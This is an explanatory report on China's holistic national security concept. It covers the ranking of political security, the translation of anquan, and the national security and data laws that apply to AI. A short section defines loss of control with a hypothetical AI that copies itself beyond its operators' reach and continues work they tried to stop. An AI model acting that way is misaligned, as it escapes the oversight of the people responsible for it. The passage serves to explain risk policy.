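# China's holistic national security concept and the ranking of AI risks

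## What China means by holistic national security

The holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观, *zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the doctrine under which the Chinese Communist Party has organised national security work since April 2014, when Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, announced it. It creates one system, under Party leadership, for matters that most governments leave to separate ministries, such as the armed forces, the food supply, culture, data and now artificial intelligence. It also ranks these matters, with the security of Party rule as the foundation. The term appears in official English texts as "a holistic approach to national security", while other translators use "comprehensive" or "overall".

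AI was added to the doctrine late, but Chinese officials and lawmakers now discuss AI risks largely in its terms, which are broad. A chatbot that repeats a forbidden political claim and an AI system that its operators can no longer switch off can both count as AI security problems in China, though they need quite different remedies. It is hard to judge how much attention each gets, and whether the doctrine's order affects this, without knowing what Xi proposed and what the words mean.

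### The speech of April 2014

The concept arrived together with a national security commission, which the Party's Central Committee decided to set up in November 2013. Xi's explanation of the decision appears in Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a reader for the university's Party study groups. He argued that China was under pressure both to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests abroad and to protect political security and social stability at home. He said that risks of every kind were multiplying and the existing security machinery could not keep up, so the country needed one strong platform to coordinate the work. According to Zhao's *国家安全蓝皮书披露国安委设立背景及职能* (2014), a press report on China's first national security "blue book", the Politburo settled the commission's structure on 24 January 2014, and the commission began operating with its first meeting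 on 15 April.

Xi chaired that meeting and told the members that China faced "the most complicated situation it ever has, internally and externally" (Zhang, 2014, *Xi outlines new strategy to protect nation*, China Daily). He responded by widening the idea of national security. The security law then in force, from 1993, dealt mainly with the duties of the state security organs, above all counter-espionage. The legislature repealed it in November 2014. In July 2015 it passed a new National Security Law, which sets tasks in eleven fields (National People's Congress, 2015, *中华人民共和国国家安全法*).

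Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the English version of the speech's official main points, consists largely of pairs of concerns that earlier policy had kept apart or weighed unequally: internal and external security; the security of territory and of people; traditional and non-traditional threats; development and security; and China's own security and that of the world. Xi asked officials to attend to both parts of each pair.

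Outside analysts put more weight on the Party's own fears. *China's new international paradigm*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, traces the wider concept to the 2008 financial crisis and the American "pivot" to Asia, which together made the world less stable and, in the institute's reading, more threatening to the Party. This explanation is compatible with Xi's account of weak coordination, and the speech supports it, since Xi said the Party should make national security its top priority "to secure its leadership role" and unite the country.

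### The formula

Party texts repeat one sentence of the speech almost word for word as the standard statement of the doctrine. It makes people's security the purpose; political security the foundation; economic security the base; military, cultural and social security the guarantees; and the promotion of international security the support. The fullest recent official statement is the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm, published on 12 May 2025. It changes the formula only by adding science and technology to the guarantees.

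English readers can easily mistake the order, because the official translations use the word "foundation" for economic security.

| Kind of security | Place in the Chinese formula | Official English of the 2014 speech | Official English of the 2025 white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's | *zongzhi* (宗旨), purpose | "ultimate goal" | "centered on" |
| Political | *genben* (根本), root or foundation | "fundamental task" | "grounded in" |
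| Economic | *jichu* (基础), base | "foundation" | "based on" |
| Military, cultural, social; by 2025 also science and technology | *baozhang* (保障), guarantee | "means of guarantee" | "dependent on" |
| International | *yituo* (依托), support | no equivalent; only "promote" | "supported by" |

*Genben* and *jichu* can both be translated as "foundation", but *genben* is stronger. It means the root of a thing, and the adjective made from it means "fundamental", while *jichu* means a base on which one builds. A bilingual text on Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security* page translates *genben* even more strongly, describing political security as "of overarching importance".

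Political security here means the security of Party leadership, the socialist system and state power. The people's security, as the purpose, and the Party's, as the foundation, thus both seem to come first. Officially, the two cannot conflict, since the white paper describes the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole". In a passage that appears in a study text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xi says that people's security holds the central place and that political security is its fundamental guarantee.

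### From eleven fields to twenty

In 2014 Xi listed eleven fields: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear matters. The list was open-ended from the start, and China has since added fields in response to events, most clearly biosecurity. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Sichuan University's *教职工政治学习资料汇编* (2020), a set of political study materials for staff, opened with remarks by Xi under a title about bringing biosecurity into the national security system.

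By November 2021, when the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history, the list had sixteen fields. "Information" had become "cyberspace", and the Party had added overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. By 2022, Party commentary listed twenty fields, having added finance, food, AI and data. The 2025 white paper also gives twenty.

The absence of AI from one of these lists proves little about policy. Each list ends with the Chinese word for "and so on" or a remark that the scope will change, and older versions stay in use. In April 2026, Zhejiang A&F University's *第 11 个全民国家安全教育日*, a text for the annual national security education day, still had the sixteen fields of 2021, which don't include AI.

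The doctrine entered the Party's constitution in October 2017, according to Zhejiang A&F University. In December 2020, Xi set out ten requirements for national security work, beginning with the Party's absolute leadership. On 15 April 2022, the Party's propaganda department and the commission's general office published an official study outline based on them. An article on the outline, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes struggle as the essential feature of national security work. In a February 2017 speech included in *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), Xi had also instructed every region to set up a system of responsibility for national security under its Party committee.

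With twenty fields, almost any policy can become a security matter. The government rejects this criticism, stating in the white paper that China opposes stretching the concept of security too far and does not seek absolute security. This is partly a criticism of other countries, which it accuses of waging trade and technology wars in the name of security. However, the Chinese text contains no test for what falls outside the concept.

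### Development and security

The pairing of development and security has mattered more for technology than the other pairs in the 2014 speech. Xi said that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition for development. In October 2020 the Central Committee wrote the coordination of the two into the guiding principles of the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 and gave security its own chapter for the first time.

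The white paper goes further in Chinese than in the official English version. Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after 1978, called development the "hard truth", meaning it was beyond argument. The white paper repeats his slogan and adds that security is a hard truth too. The Chinese text also says that not developing is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全), which the official English softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity". The English version omits a sentence acknowledging that other countries still control some key core technologies.

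Under this pairing, an AI system that causes harm is a security problem, and so is a national AI industry that falls behind. The white paper lists AI among the fields where the state is planning ahead for technological self-reliance and, some pages later, among the technologies that need a security barrier. Officials can therefore cite the doctrine either to slow a risky AI project or to speed it up.

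China's official texts do not say whether development or security takes precedence when they conflict, although MERICS reads the Xi era as one in which development goals became part of protecting national security. The white paper calls high-quality development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority", with the two meant to be kept in a dynamic balance. Officials must therefore consider both, but the leadership of the day decides how much weight each receives.

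### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全), the word for "security" in the doctrine's name, is the everyday Chinese word for being free from danger. It covers both "safety," which in English is mostly about accidents, and "security," which is about attacks and threats.

The Chinese term AI *anquan* (人工智能安全) covers both AI safety and AI security. For example, a hospital may use an AI model to find tumours in X-ray images. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly darker images than those the model learned from, the model may begin to miss tumours. An English speaker would call this an AI safety problem because nobody intended it. If an intruder breaks into the hospital's training data and labels images with tumours as healthy, the next version of the model may also miss tumours. The patients suffer the same harm, but an English speaker would call this an AI security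 problem because an attacker caused it.

Chinese writers can distinguish safety from security, often by the noun they put before *anquan*. *Shipin anquan* (食品安全) is food safety, meaning that food does not poison people, and *liangshi anquan* (粮食安全) is food security, meaning that there is enough grain. No such pair of nouns exists for AI. Legal definitions do not help much either. The Data Security Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), defines data *anquan* as a condition in which data is effectively protected and lawfully used, together with the ability to maintain that condition. The definition does not distinguish between accidents and enemies as threats to that condition.

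Translators still have to choose between "safety" and "security", and official translations differ. The white paper has a heading on ensuring that emerging fields are *anquan* and reliable. The official English version has "security and reliability", while an English summary by the state news agency Xinhua, reproduced in Erickson (2025), *New White Paper*, has "safety and reliability". Under the same heading, a single *anquan* covers networks, data and AI, which the official translators rendered as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". They also used both words for biology and nuclear power.

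Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. In a translated Chinese document, "AI safety" may suggest research on whether advanced systems will stay under human control when the original is about leaked data, while a passage about "AI security" may actually concern that research. English readers would not expect either phrase to cover information content security (信息内容安全), which is also a kind of *anquan* and means controlling what AI systems and online services output, especially on political subjects. The harms a text lists are a more reliable guide to its meaning than the label.

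### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. Such a system might help a small group make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out cyberattacks with little human direction.

Loss of control is the frontier risk that an AI system itself acts against human intent in ways people cannot stop or correct. Both conditions are necessary, so if a model gives dangerous advice and its developer withdraws it the same afternoon, the failure is serious but people are still in control. They would have lost control if, for example, a system had copied itself to computers its operators could not reach and carried on with work they had tried to end.

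Loss of control fits awkwardly into the English division between safety and security. It starts like an accident, because nobody wants it, but once it is under way, the operators face an AI system that resists them much as an intruder would. A Chinese official can call it an *anquan* problem without deciding between the two. The official still has to decide which of the twenty fields it belongs to. AI is the obvious answer, but science and technology or cyberspace are also plausible, and the choice affects which agency takes charge.

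### Who does what

The Central National Security Commission (CNSC), which Xi chaired in April 2014, is at the top. It is also called the National Security Commission, the Central Commission for National Security and, in the first China Daily report, a "State security commission" in English texts. The last name is misleading because the commission is a Party organ. It sets strategy and coordinates the agencies below it. For example, the National People's Congress made the "central national security leading body" responsible for decisions on data security work and the national data security strategy. The white paper names two general strategies from its period, an outline and a plan for 2021 to 2025, but does not describe their contents.

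The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service and is also responsible for political security. Its minister, Chen Yixin, is one of the doctrine's main public interpreters. In a 2024 essay for the doctrine's tenth anniversary, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, he counted Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, national security education and the growth of security legislation among the decade's achievements. He also called for more technological self-reliance and better tools against foreign sanctions.

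Day-to-day rules for AI come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes it as an unusual hybrid that answers to both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. The CAC is the general office of a Party commission on cyberspace. Xi founded the commission as a leading group in February 2014, two months before the national security speech, and reportedly handed it to his close aide Cai Qi in 2023. The CAC began by managing and censoring online content, and later gained powers over network equipment, security reviews, exports of important data and online privacy. It had long experience of judging content before it was asked to judge what an AI system might do on its own.

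TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, handles technical detail under the CAC's guidance. Its members write standards that companies use to show they comply with the rules. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the most detailed official catalogue of AI risks. The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "safety" in the framework's English title and as "security" in the committee's name.

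### AI in the 2025 white paper

The white paper mentions AI throughout, usually alongside other technologies. Its survey of world affairs describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as a double-edged sword. It says these technologies bring risks that are hard to foresee and may even reshape the international security landscape. The chapter on China's own security calls emerging fields a "new frontier for national security" where governance has fallen behind innovation. The government reports that it has built a system to supervise and assess AI *anquan*, and protective measures that cover staff, technology, infrastructure and management. It promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles, and calls for a proper balance between technology and employment. Internationally, it cites its Global AI Governance Initiative and a United Nations resolution on helping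 countries build AI capacity.

Apart from harm to jobs, these passages name almost no specific harms. The paper mentions neither AI systems escaping control nor AI systems spreading forbidden ideas, so we cannot tell from it alone which of the two worries Beijing more.

AI's position in the list of fields doesn't show how highly Beijing ranks AI risks. AI is nineteenth of twenty, just ahead of data, but most of the newer fields are at the end of the list. Nuclear security is only thirteenth, and nobody supposes that Beijing considers nuclear accidents less important than food supply. The formula doesn't list AI separately, and the nearest heading is science and technology, one of the guarantees. Political security is the field whose rank the drafters state explicitly. They call it the "lifeline" of national security and write that China plans its work in every other field from the standpoint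 of protecting political security.

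## Political security and why it ranks first

Political security has the highest stated rank of the twenty fields, and its official definition covers more than the Party's hold on office. The study text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences defines it as a condition in which a country's political system (state power, political institutions and ideology) is relatively free from danger, together with the ability to prevent and handle risks in time to keep good political order. For China, the core is the security of state power and institutions.

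### Regime, institutions and ideology

Regime security (政权安全), which official translators call the security of state power, concerns who rules, while institutional security (制度安全) concerns the arrangements through which they rule. In the 2025 white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, these arrangements include the people's congresses, the minor parties that accept Communist leadership, and regional autonomy for ethnic minorities. A reform that let courts overrule Party committees would weaken institutional security even if the same leaders stayed in office.

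Ideological security (意识形态安全) concerns the Party's hold over public ideas, values and information. It belongs to political security but not to the core, and its role is mainly protective. In China Leadership Monitor's *The Edge of an Abyss*, Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at CSIS, quotes Xi as saying that "the disintegration of a regime often begins in the realm of ideology". Tang Aijun of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues that ideology gives a government its legitimacy, and that a government that can no longer defend its legitimacy is in serious danger. In an analysis that CSIS published in translation as *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*, Tang also accuses Western countries of exporting liberal values to overthrow the Party.

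The white paper treats public order separately from political security. It covers murder, fraud, workplace accidents and natural disasters in a different part of the text and uses different measures of success. For public order, it cites 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024 and 21,800 workplace accidents. For political security, it cites surveys in which over 90 percent of Chinese respondents trusted the government. A burglary ring harms public order without challenging the Party's right to rule. The Party sees a peaceful petition for competitive elections as a political threat, even though it harms nobody. Some matters, such as separatism in Xinjiang, fall under both headings.

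People's security (人民安全) covers the population's lives, health, property and lawful rights. It overlaps with public order, since both include protection from crime and accidents. People's security and political security protect different things, so the Party has to explain how the two fit together.

### Three readings of "foundation"

Calling political security the root (*genben*) of national security doesn't tell an official what to do when protecting it would cost lives or growth. The word allows at least three readings:

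- **Strict priority:** political security wins every conflict, however small the political gain and however large the loss elsewhere.
- **Precondition:** nothing else can be secure if Party rule collapses, so officials must keep that rule safe, but once it is safe they may put other goals first.
- **Rhetoric:** the word is a declaration of loyalty, and leaders remain free to weigh political security against other goals case by case.

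Suppose tests show that a factory has polluted a city's drinking water. Publishing the results would prevent illness but embarrass the local Party committee. Under strict priority, the committee hides the results if publication would do the Party any net harm. Under the precondition reading, it publishes them, because embarrassing one local committee does not endanger Party rule. If the word is only rhetoric, the committee weighs illness against embarrassment, and might publish even at some risk to Party rule.

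Officials describe political security as a strict priority mostly when they instruct other officials. Chen, the minister of state security, wrote in 2024 that political security is "the highest national security" (最高的国家安全), a phrase missing from the English translation that CSIS published. The white paper has a heading on keeping political security "in first place" (摆在首位). Neither text describes and resolves a conflict between political security and another goal, so these statements don't show that political security always prevails.

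The Party's reasons for the ranking mostly support the precondition reading. In the Academy's text, political security guarantees the other fields a functioning state, and without it their security is out of the question. According to the white paper, China would fall into "fragmentation and disarray" without political security, which would harm the people's fundamental and long-term interests. An article on a website run by the Party's personnel department, quoted by Blanchette, compares political security to the heart, without which even the strongest body dies. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, argued from history in a text CSIS translated as *Why Is Political Security the Foundation of National Security?*. The text opens with the demonstrations in Tunisia in December 2010 and links political security to the "life and death of the Party and country".

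These arguments do not fully justify ranking political security first. Even if China would fall apart without the Party, that would show only that collapse must be avoided, not that every small gain in the Party's security is worth more than a large gain in public health. If the Party is already secure, the state can spend additional resources on other risks.

The official English wordings support different readings. "Grounded in" suggests a precondition, while "the fundamental task" sounds more like an order of priority. China Daily (2025) kept the second phrase in its abstract of the white paper.

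The texts also give some support for trade-offs, but the relevant passages balance security as a whole against growth or openness, or rank risks by size. They do not present political security itself as something to give up in exchange for another good. The Chinese version of the white paper describes national security as "relative" (相对), a word that the official English version leaves out. The government also asks officials to balance order with vitality, and social stability with citizens' rights. The Party's 2022 study outline, in the part that the Center for Strategic Translation translated as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, likens development and security to a bird's two wings or a cart's two wheels. The white paper also ranks risks by scale. Officials must give priority to risks that could delay or derail national rejuvenation, the Party's goal of restoring China's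 strength and standing. An epidemic or a financial crash could qualify without starting as a political problem.

Officially, no such conflict can arise. Since April 2018, Xi has called for the "organic unity" of people's security, political security and the supremacy of national interests. In the Academy's text, he says that only this unity can secure a good life for the people, long-term rule for the Party and lasting stability for the country.

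If political security and people's security are one, officials need no rule for choosing between them. In practice, an official who faces a conflict between the two has to describe it as something else, such as a clash between the people's short-term wishes and their long-term interests. Since the Party decides what those long-term interests are, treating the two kinds of security as one tends to favour political security without openly ranking it above people's lives.

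### How other risks turn political

The precondition reading would leave officials considerable freedom if they could tell which problems threaten Party rule, but Xi has warned that they often cannot. Ten days after announcing the doctrine, he said that the threats China faced were "interlocked and can be mutually activated" (translation from Greitens 2021, *Internal Security & Grand Strategy*). Sheena Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas, considers this idea key to understanding the doctrine. On this view, a danger in one field can set off a danger in another, and a foreign threat can set off a domestic one.

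A local bank failure shows how this might happen. Savers lose their money, which is an economic problem. They gather outside the city government and scuffle with police, which makes it a problem of public order. If they then conclude that officials protected the bank's owners, and people in other cities agree, the Party's right to rule is in question.

In *The Logic of Political Security from the Perspective Of Political Trust Risk* (2021), Hu Xiangming of Beihang University in Beijing links political security to trust. He distinguishes the trust that parts of the political system have in one another from the trust that citizens and other outsiders have in the system, and argues that a loss of either can become a political security problem.

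The Party asks officials to break this chain early. The Academy's text calls on them to cut the channels through which risks in one field become risks in another, and to avoid "cross-infection" (交叉感染). It also warns against "political paralysis", in which an official cannot sense an enemy or tell right from wrong. Xi's ten requirements include a similar demand, which China Daily (2023) translates as a call to "nip in the bud any latent danger" that may cause a major threat.

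Greitens traces how this thinking changed policing. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the guiding slogan was "stability maintenance". In 2015 Meng Jianzhu, then the Party's top official for law enforcement, implied that this approach had relied too much on suppression and called "prevention and control" (防控, *fangkong*) the correct direction. In 2019 Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, told police chiefs to always put preventing political risks first.

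*Fangkong* is also a public health term, and Greitens argues that the medical language affects policing. Meng spoke of immunising the body politic, and officials in Xinjiang compared separatism and religious extremism to tumours and viruses. By this logic, the police may "treat" people who have done nothing threatening but whom officials consider susceptible to the wrong ideas, just as doctors vaccinate people before they have symptoms.

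Prevention brings the precondition reading closer to strict priority. If any problem might become political, an official cannot safely set political security aside even when the present danger is small. Officials also have more to fear from missing a threat than from imagining one. Blanchette gives the example of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people southwest of Beijing, whose Party committee planned to guard against colour revolutions (popular uprisings that the Party blames on foreign plots), jihadist activity and infiltration by overseas Catholics. He considers it highly unlikely that any of these would happen there.

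The same logic can raise the rank of an ordinary risk. Contaminated milk or an unsafe mine can anger people across the country, so officials have a political reason to deal with it before anyone is hurt. Greitens describes a change like this in how corruption is treated. Xi's anti-corruption campaign targets both criminals and the officials who shelter them, on the view that collusion endangers the Party's rule as well as citizens' safety and money. The danger is that officials address the anger but not its cause, for example by silencing the parents of sick children and leaving the milk on sale.

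### What scholars make of the ranking

Greitens and Blanchette both conclude that the doctrine mainly protects the Party. Greitens argues that when the Party speaks of national security, it means the security of its own rule, and that internal security is a goal of Chinese strategy in its own right. Blanchette proposes "CCP security" as a more accurate name for political security. In his view, the ranking in practice puts the Party as an organisation above the well-being of the Chinese people. MERICS comes close to this view, since it sees even development goals as now serving national security.

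In *非传统的总体国家安全观* (2014), published in the doctrine's first year, Liu Yuejin, a scholar of national security at the University of International Relations in Beijing, argued that the doctrine broke with traditional security thinking partly because it made people's security the purpose. Liu and Liu (2024), in *National Security "Itself" and "Related"*, defined national security as the sum of the security of all citizens, in all fields and at all levels. That definition is hard to reconcile with Blanchette's account, which puts the Party's security at the core.

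Liu Yuejin and Blanchette disagree partly about which clause of the formula matters more. Liu's view fits the stated purpose, but Blanchette's fits the instructions better. The government tells officials to plan every other field from the standpoint of political security and gives no such instruction for people's security.

Greitens and Blanchette differ on where the Party sees the main danger. She describes a system more focused on internal threats than Western strategies are, while he argues that the doctrine moved the focus from internal to external risks. He cites a People's Daily commentary in which Xi gives priority to "global risks" that might interrupt national rejuvenation. This is weak support, because the Chinese word in Xi's sentence, *quanjuxing* (全局性), means "affecting the whole situation". The white paper's official translation uses "systemic", and a systemic risk can be domestic.

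The open debate inside China is about how much security is enough. In *Wang Jisi on The Relationship Between National Security and Other National Objectives* (2025), Wang Jisi of Peking University lists security alongside wealth, belief, justice and freedom as goals that states pursue and that sometimes conflict. He warns that demands for security have no limit while wealth does, and he wants clear boundaries for national security. His colleague Qi Haotian, in *国家安全系统理论刍议* (2023), treats national security as a complex system that adapts to change, and cautions against both too little intervention and the pursuit of absolute control.

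The length of the list is also in dispute. Wang Yizhou, another Peking University professor, told a conference in April 2022 that a growing list of security concerns could overwhelm ministries and misguide national decisions. Liu and Liu reply, in effect, that including every field is not overreach. They think overreach begins when people count threats, such as terrorism or Covid-19, or protective work, such as policing, as part of national security itself.

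These scholars do not challenge the top rank of political security. Their silence is weak evidence of agreement, since few academics in China could safely argue against it in print. Jia Qingguo, who sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, nevertheless argued for restraint in a way that takes the Party's survival seriously. Mai reports in *Remember the Soviet Union, top Chinese policy adviser says* that Jia wrote that decades of huge military spending left Soviet citizens poor and lost the state their political support. By this reasoning, a party that wants to keep power has a reason to limit what it spends on security.

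### Covid-19 as a test

China's response to Covid-19 brought people's security, economic security and political security into conflict, and the balance between them shifted over three years. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, while local officials played down the outbreak. They put public calm ahead of public health, as would be expected if political security always came first. The central leadership soon decided that the outbreak itself was the greater danger and locked Wuhan down on 23 January. In March, central investigators found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it.

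For most of the next two years, the goals of saving lives and protecting the Party coincided. China reported few deaths, and the Party presented this as proof that its system worked. Greitens notes that pandemic control used and strengthened the public security system's existing infrastructure.

The more contagious Omicron variant made the zero-Covid policy far more damaging. In spring 2022, Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, locked down for around two months, and some residents struggled to get food or medical care. China's economy grew by 3 percent that year, against a target of about 5.5 percent. On 5 May, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, said that the Party's nature and purpose determined the policy, and called for a struggle against any speech that distorted, doubted or rejected it. After that, a doctor or economist who argued that the lockdowns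 did more harm than good was also questioning the Party.

In late November, ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for hindering escape and rescue. Protests followed in several cities, and some people in Shanghai called on Xi and the Party to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most restrictions. It later reported nearly 60,000 Covid-related hospital deaths in about five weeks, and outside estimates of the total are far higher.

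Strict priority can explain each of these decisions, but only if the leaders' view of what threatened them changed each time, so that silence seemed to protect the Party in early January 2020 and lockdown seemed to protect it three weeks later. A reading this flexible could not have predicted much. The precondition reading does not easily explain May 2022, when the leadership suppressed debate about costs although Party rule was not close to collapse. Trade-offs better explain December 2022, when the virus was already spreading faster than the controls could contain it, local governments were short of money, and the leaders accepted many deaths to end the restrictions. The protests may have hastened the decision, but their timing does not prove that they caused it.

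In both January 2020 and May 2022, officials treated a warning about harm to health or the economy as a political threat, which made the harm more difficult to discuss. The ranking of political security mattered most once they had made that judgement. Experts could then no longer treat the lockdown as a health measure and weigh it against the harm it caused without some risk to themselves.

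## How national security and data laws reach AI

Officials learn what they must protect from speeches and study outlines, but these do not bind companies. China uses statutes to do that, and three of them apply the holistic national security concept to the technology industry: the National Security Law of 2015, the Data Security Law of 2021, and the Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and amended with effect from 1 January 2026. The first two do not mention AI. The amendment added the Cybersecurity Law's only article on AI.

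The wording of a Chinese statute is a fair first guide to its legal force. Many articles begin with "the state" (国家) and describe what the government will do, so no company can break them. An article that imposes a duty on companies normally names a type of company, such as a "network operator", uses the word "shall" (应当) and has a matching penalty in a later chapter. Some articles use "shall" but have no matching penalty. A regulator can still cite these to a company that wants to stay on good terms with it, but can't use them to impose a fine.

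### The National Security Law

Article 2 of China's National Security Law defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable growth and the state's other major interests are relatively free from danger, together with the capability to keep them so. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, omits "relatively" (相对) from its translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), but the Hong Kong government's English version keeps it.

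The phrase about other major interests lets officials treat a new danger as a national security matter without amending the law. The reference to capability also widens the definition, because a country that could not detect or stop a dangerous AI system would be insecure under Article 2 even before anyone came to harm. So would a country whose AI industry depended on foreign chips.

Article 3 puts the 2014 formula into law almost word for word, with people's security as the purpose and political security as the root. The article guides "national security work", most of which officials do, and the law gives companies and citizens no way to ask a court to apply the ranking.

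Article 15 sets out what political security means in law. The state upholds Party leadership and the socialist system, and it prevents and punishes treason, separatism, subversion, incitement to subversion, the leaking of state secrets and infiltration by foreign forces. Incitement matters most for AI because it consists of words, which chatbots produce. Article 23, on culture, commits the state to promoting "socialist core values", resisting harmful culture and holding what DigiChina translates as "the initiative" in ideology. The Chinese word, *zhudaoquan* (主导权), is stronger and closer to "the dominant position".

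Articles 24 and 25 both use the word "controllable", apparently out of worry that a foreign supplier or an intruder could control systems on which China depends. Article 24 calls for "indigenous, controllable" (自主可控) technology in a passage about domestic innovation, intellectual property and secrecy. Article 25 calls for core network technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields to be "secure and controllable" (安全可控), then covers hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of harmful information. Readers concerned about loss of control over AI may read more into the word than the drafters intended. A model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips could pass as "indigenous, controllable" technology even if its developers had no reliable way to stop it.

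Article 59 creates national security review, in which the government examines a deal, product or project before or while it goes ahead. The review covers foreign investment, certain goods and key technologies, network products and services, construction projects, and "other major matters and activities" that affect or may affect national security. An AI model could fall under at least three of these categories. Article 60 requires ministries to conduct reviews according to laws and administrative regulations, so the details are set elsewhere, including in the other two statutes.

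The National Security Law imposes duties on companies. Article 77 requires every citizen and organisation to report clues about acts that harm national security, provide evidence truthfully, and support the security services, the police and the military. Article 79 requires businesses to cooperate with security measures. An AI lab must therefore help the authorities, perhaps by handing over a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, but these duties don't cover how it builds or tests a model. The law sets no fines, and Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws.

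The law requires more foresight within the government. Under Articles 55 and 56, the state draws up contingency plans for risks in every field, and departments regularly send risk assessments to the central national security leading body, a role the CNSC fills. These articles would cover a plan for an AI system that escapes control. Officials may well have written one, but the articles do not require anyone to publish it.

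### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law reaches AI through its definitions. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, and says "data handling" includes collecting, storing, using, processing, transmitting, providing and disclosing data. A lab that trains an AI model is therefore handling data, which makes it a data handler under the law.

Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires those who preserve data security to adopt the doctrine, which the official English version calls "the holistic approach to national security". Article 5 gives the CNSC overall direction of data security and requires it to set up a mechanism to coordinate the many agencies below it. Under Article 6, ministries supervise data in their own sectors, the police and the security services supervise it within their duties, and the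 CAC coordinates the supervision of online data.

Article 21 sorts data by two tests: how important the data is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used it. The article names two protected classes and leaves all other data outside them:

- **Important data** (重要数据) is whatever the authorities list in catalogues. A national coordination mechanism oversees the catalogues, and each region, department and sector draws up its own.
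- **Core data** (国家核心数据) is data that bears on national security, on the backbone of the economy, or on major matters of public welfare and interest. It falls under a "stricter management system", which the law does not describe.

The law does not define important data further, so a company depends on the catalogues. *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the example of draft rules for the car industry that the CAC published in May 2021. The draft counted data on the flow of vehicles and people in important and sensitive areas as important data. A carmaker's driving records could therefore become a security matter because of where its customers drove.

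Article 21 protects data from people who might steal or misuse it. Its tests don't cover what a system might do after learning from the data. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are electronic records, which makes them data on a literal reading of Article 3. Regulators could put the weights of a powerful model in a catalogue and require its developer to guard them against theft. That would help against one frontier risk, the misuse of a stolen model, but not against a model that acted against its developer's intent on the developer's own computers.

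Article 24 applies national security review to any data handling that affects or may affect national security. Review decisions made according to law are final. A company could object that the reviewers had not followed the law, but the article names no one to hear the complaint.

The case of the ride-hailing company Didi shows how powerful a review can be. In July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, the CAC opened a review under rules that predated the Data Security Law, which took effect that September. It ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars. Only the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover, could support a penalty that large. The CAC said that some of Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, but it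 withheld the details on national security grounds.

Chapter IV of the Data Security Law sets out the everyday duties of data handlers. Article 27 requires every handler to have a data security management system, train its staff and take technical precautions. Handlers of important data must also put a named person and a management body in charge. Article 29 requires companies to watch for risks, fix leaks at once, and tell users and regulators about incidents. Article 30 requires regular risk assessments for important data. These must cover the type and amount of data, how the company handles it, the security risks and the measures against them.

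Article 28 is the closest the three statutes come to a general ethical duty on AI developers. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it covers both data handling and "research and development of new data technologies". Such work must promote economic and social development, increase the people's well-being and conform to social morals and ethics. An AI system that escaped human control would hardly meet that standard. However, Article 45 sets fines for breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, but none for breaches of Article 28.

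An ordinary breach of any of the three punishable articles carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for a company. If the company refuses to correct the problem, or causes a large leak or similar harm, the fine rises to as much as 2 million yuan and regulators may suspend its business or revoke its licence. Violating the core data system in a way that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and can lead to prosecution. Even the maximum fine, about 1.5 million dollars, is small for a leading AI company, which has more to fear from losing its licence.

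### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The amendment added Article 3, which places cybersecurity work under Party leadership and the holistic national security concept, and calls for planning development and security together. It also added Article 20, which covers AI.

Under Article 20 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026), the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", and promotes the use and healthy development of AI. A second paragraph encourages the use of AI in cyber defence. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, and the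 chapter on legal liability sets no penalty for it because developers cannot violate it. Article 20 gives regulators a statutory reason to write AI risk rules but does not specify which risks those rules should cover.

Other parts of the law do bind AI companies, because Article 76 defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. The same article defines cybersecurity to include protection from "accidents affecting networks" as well as from attacks, so *anquan* in this statute explicitly covers both safety and security, at least for networks.

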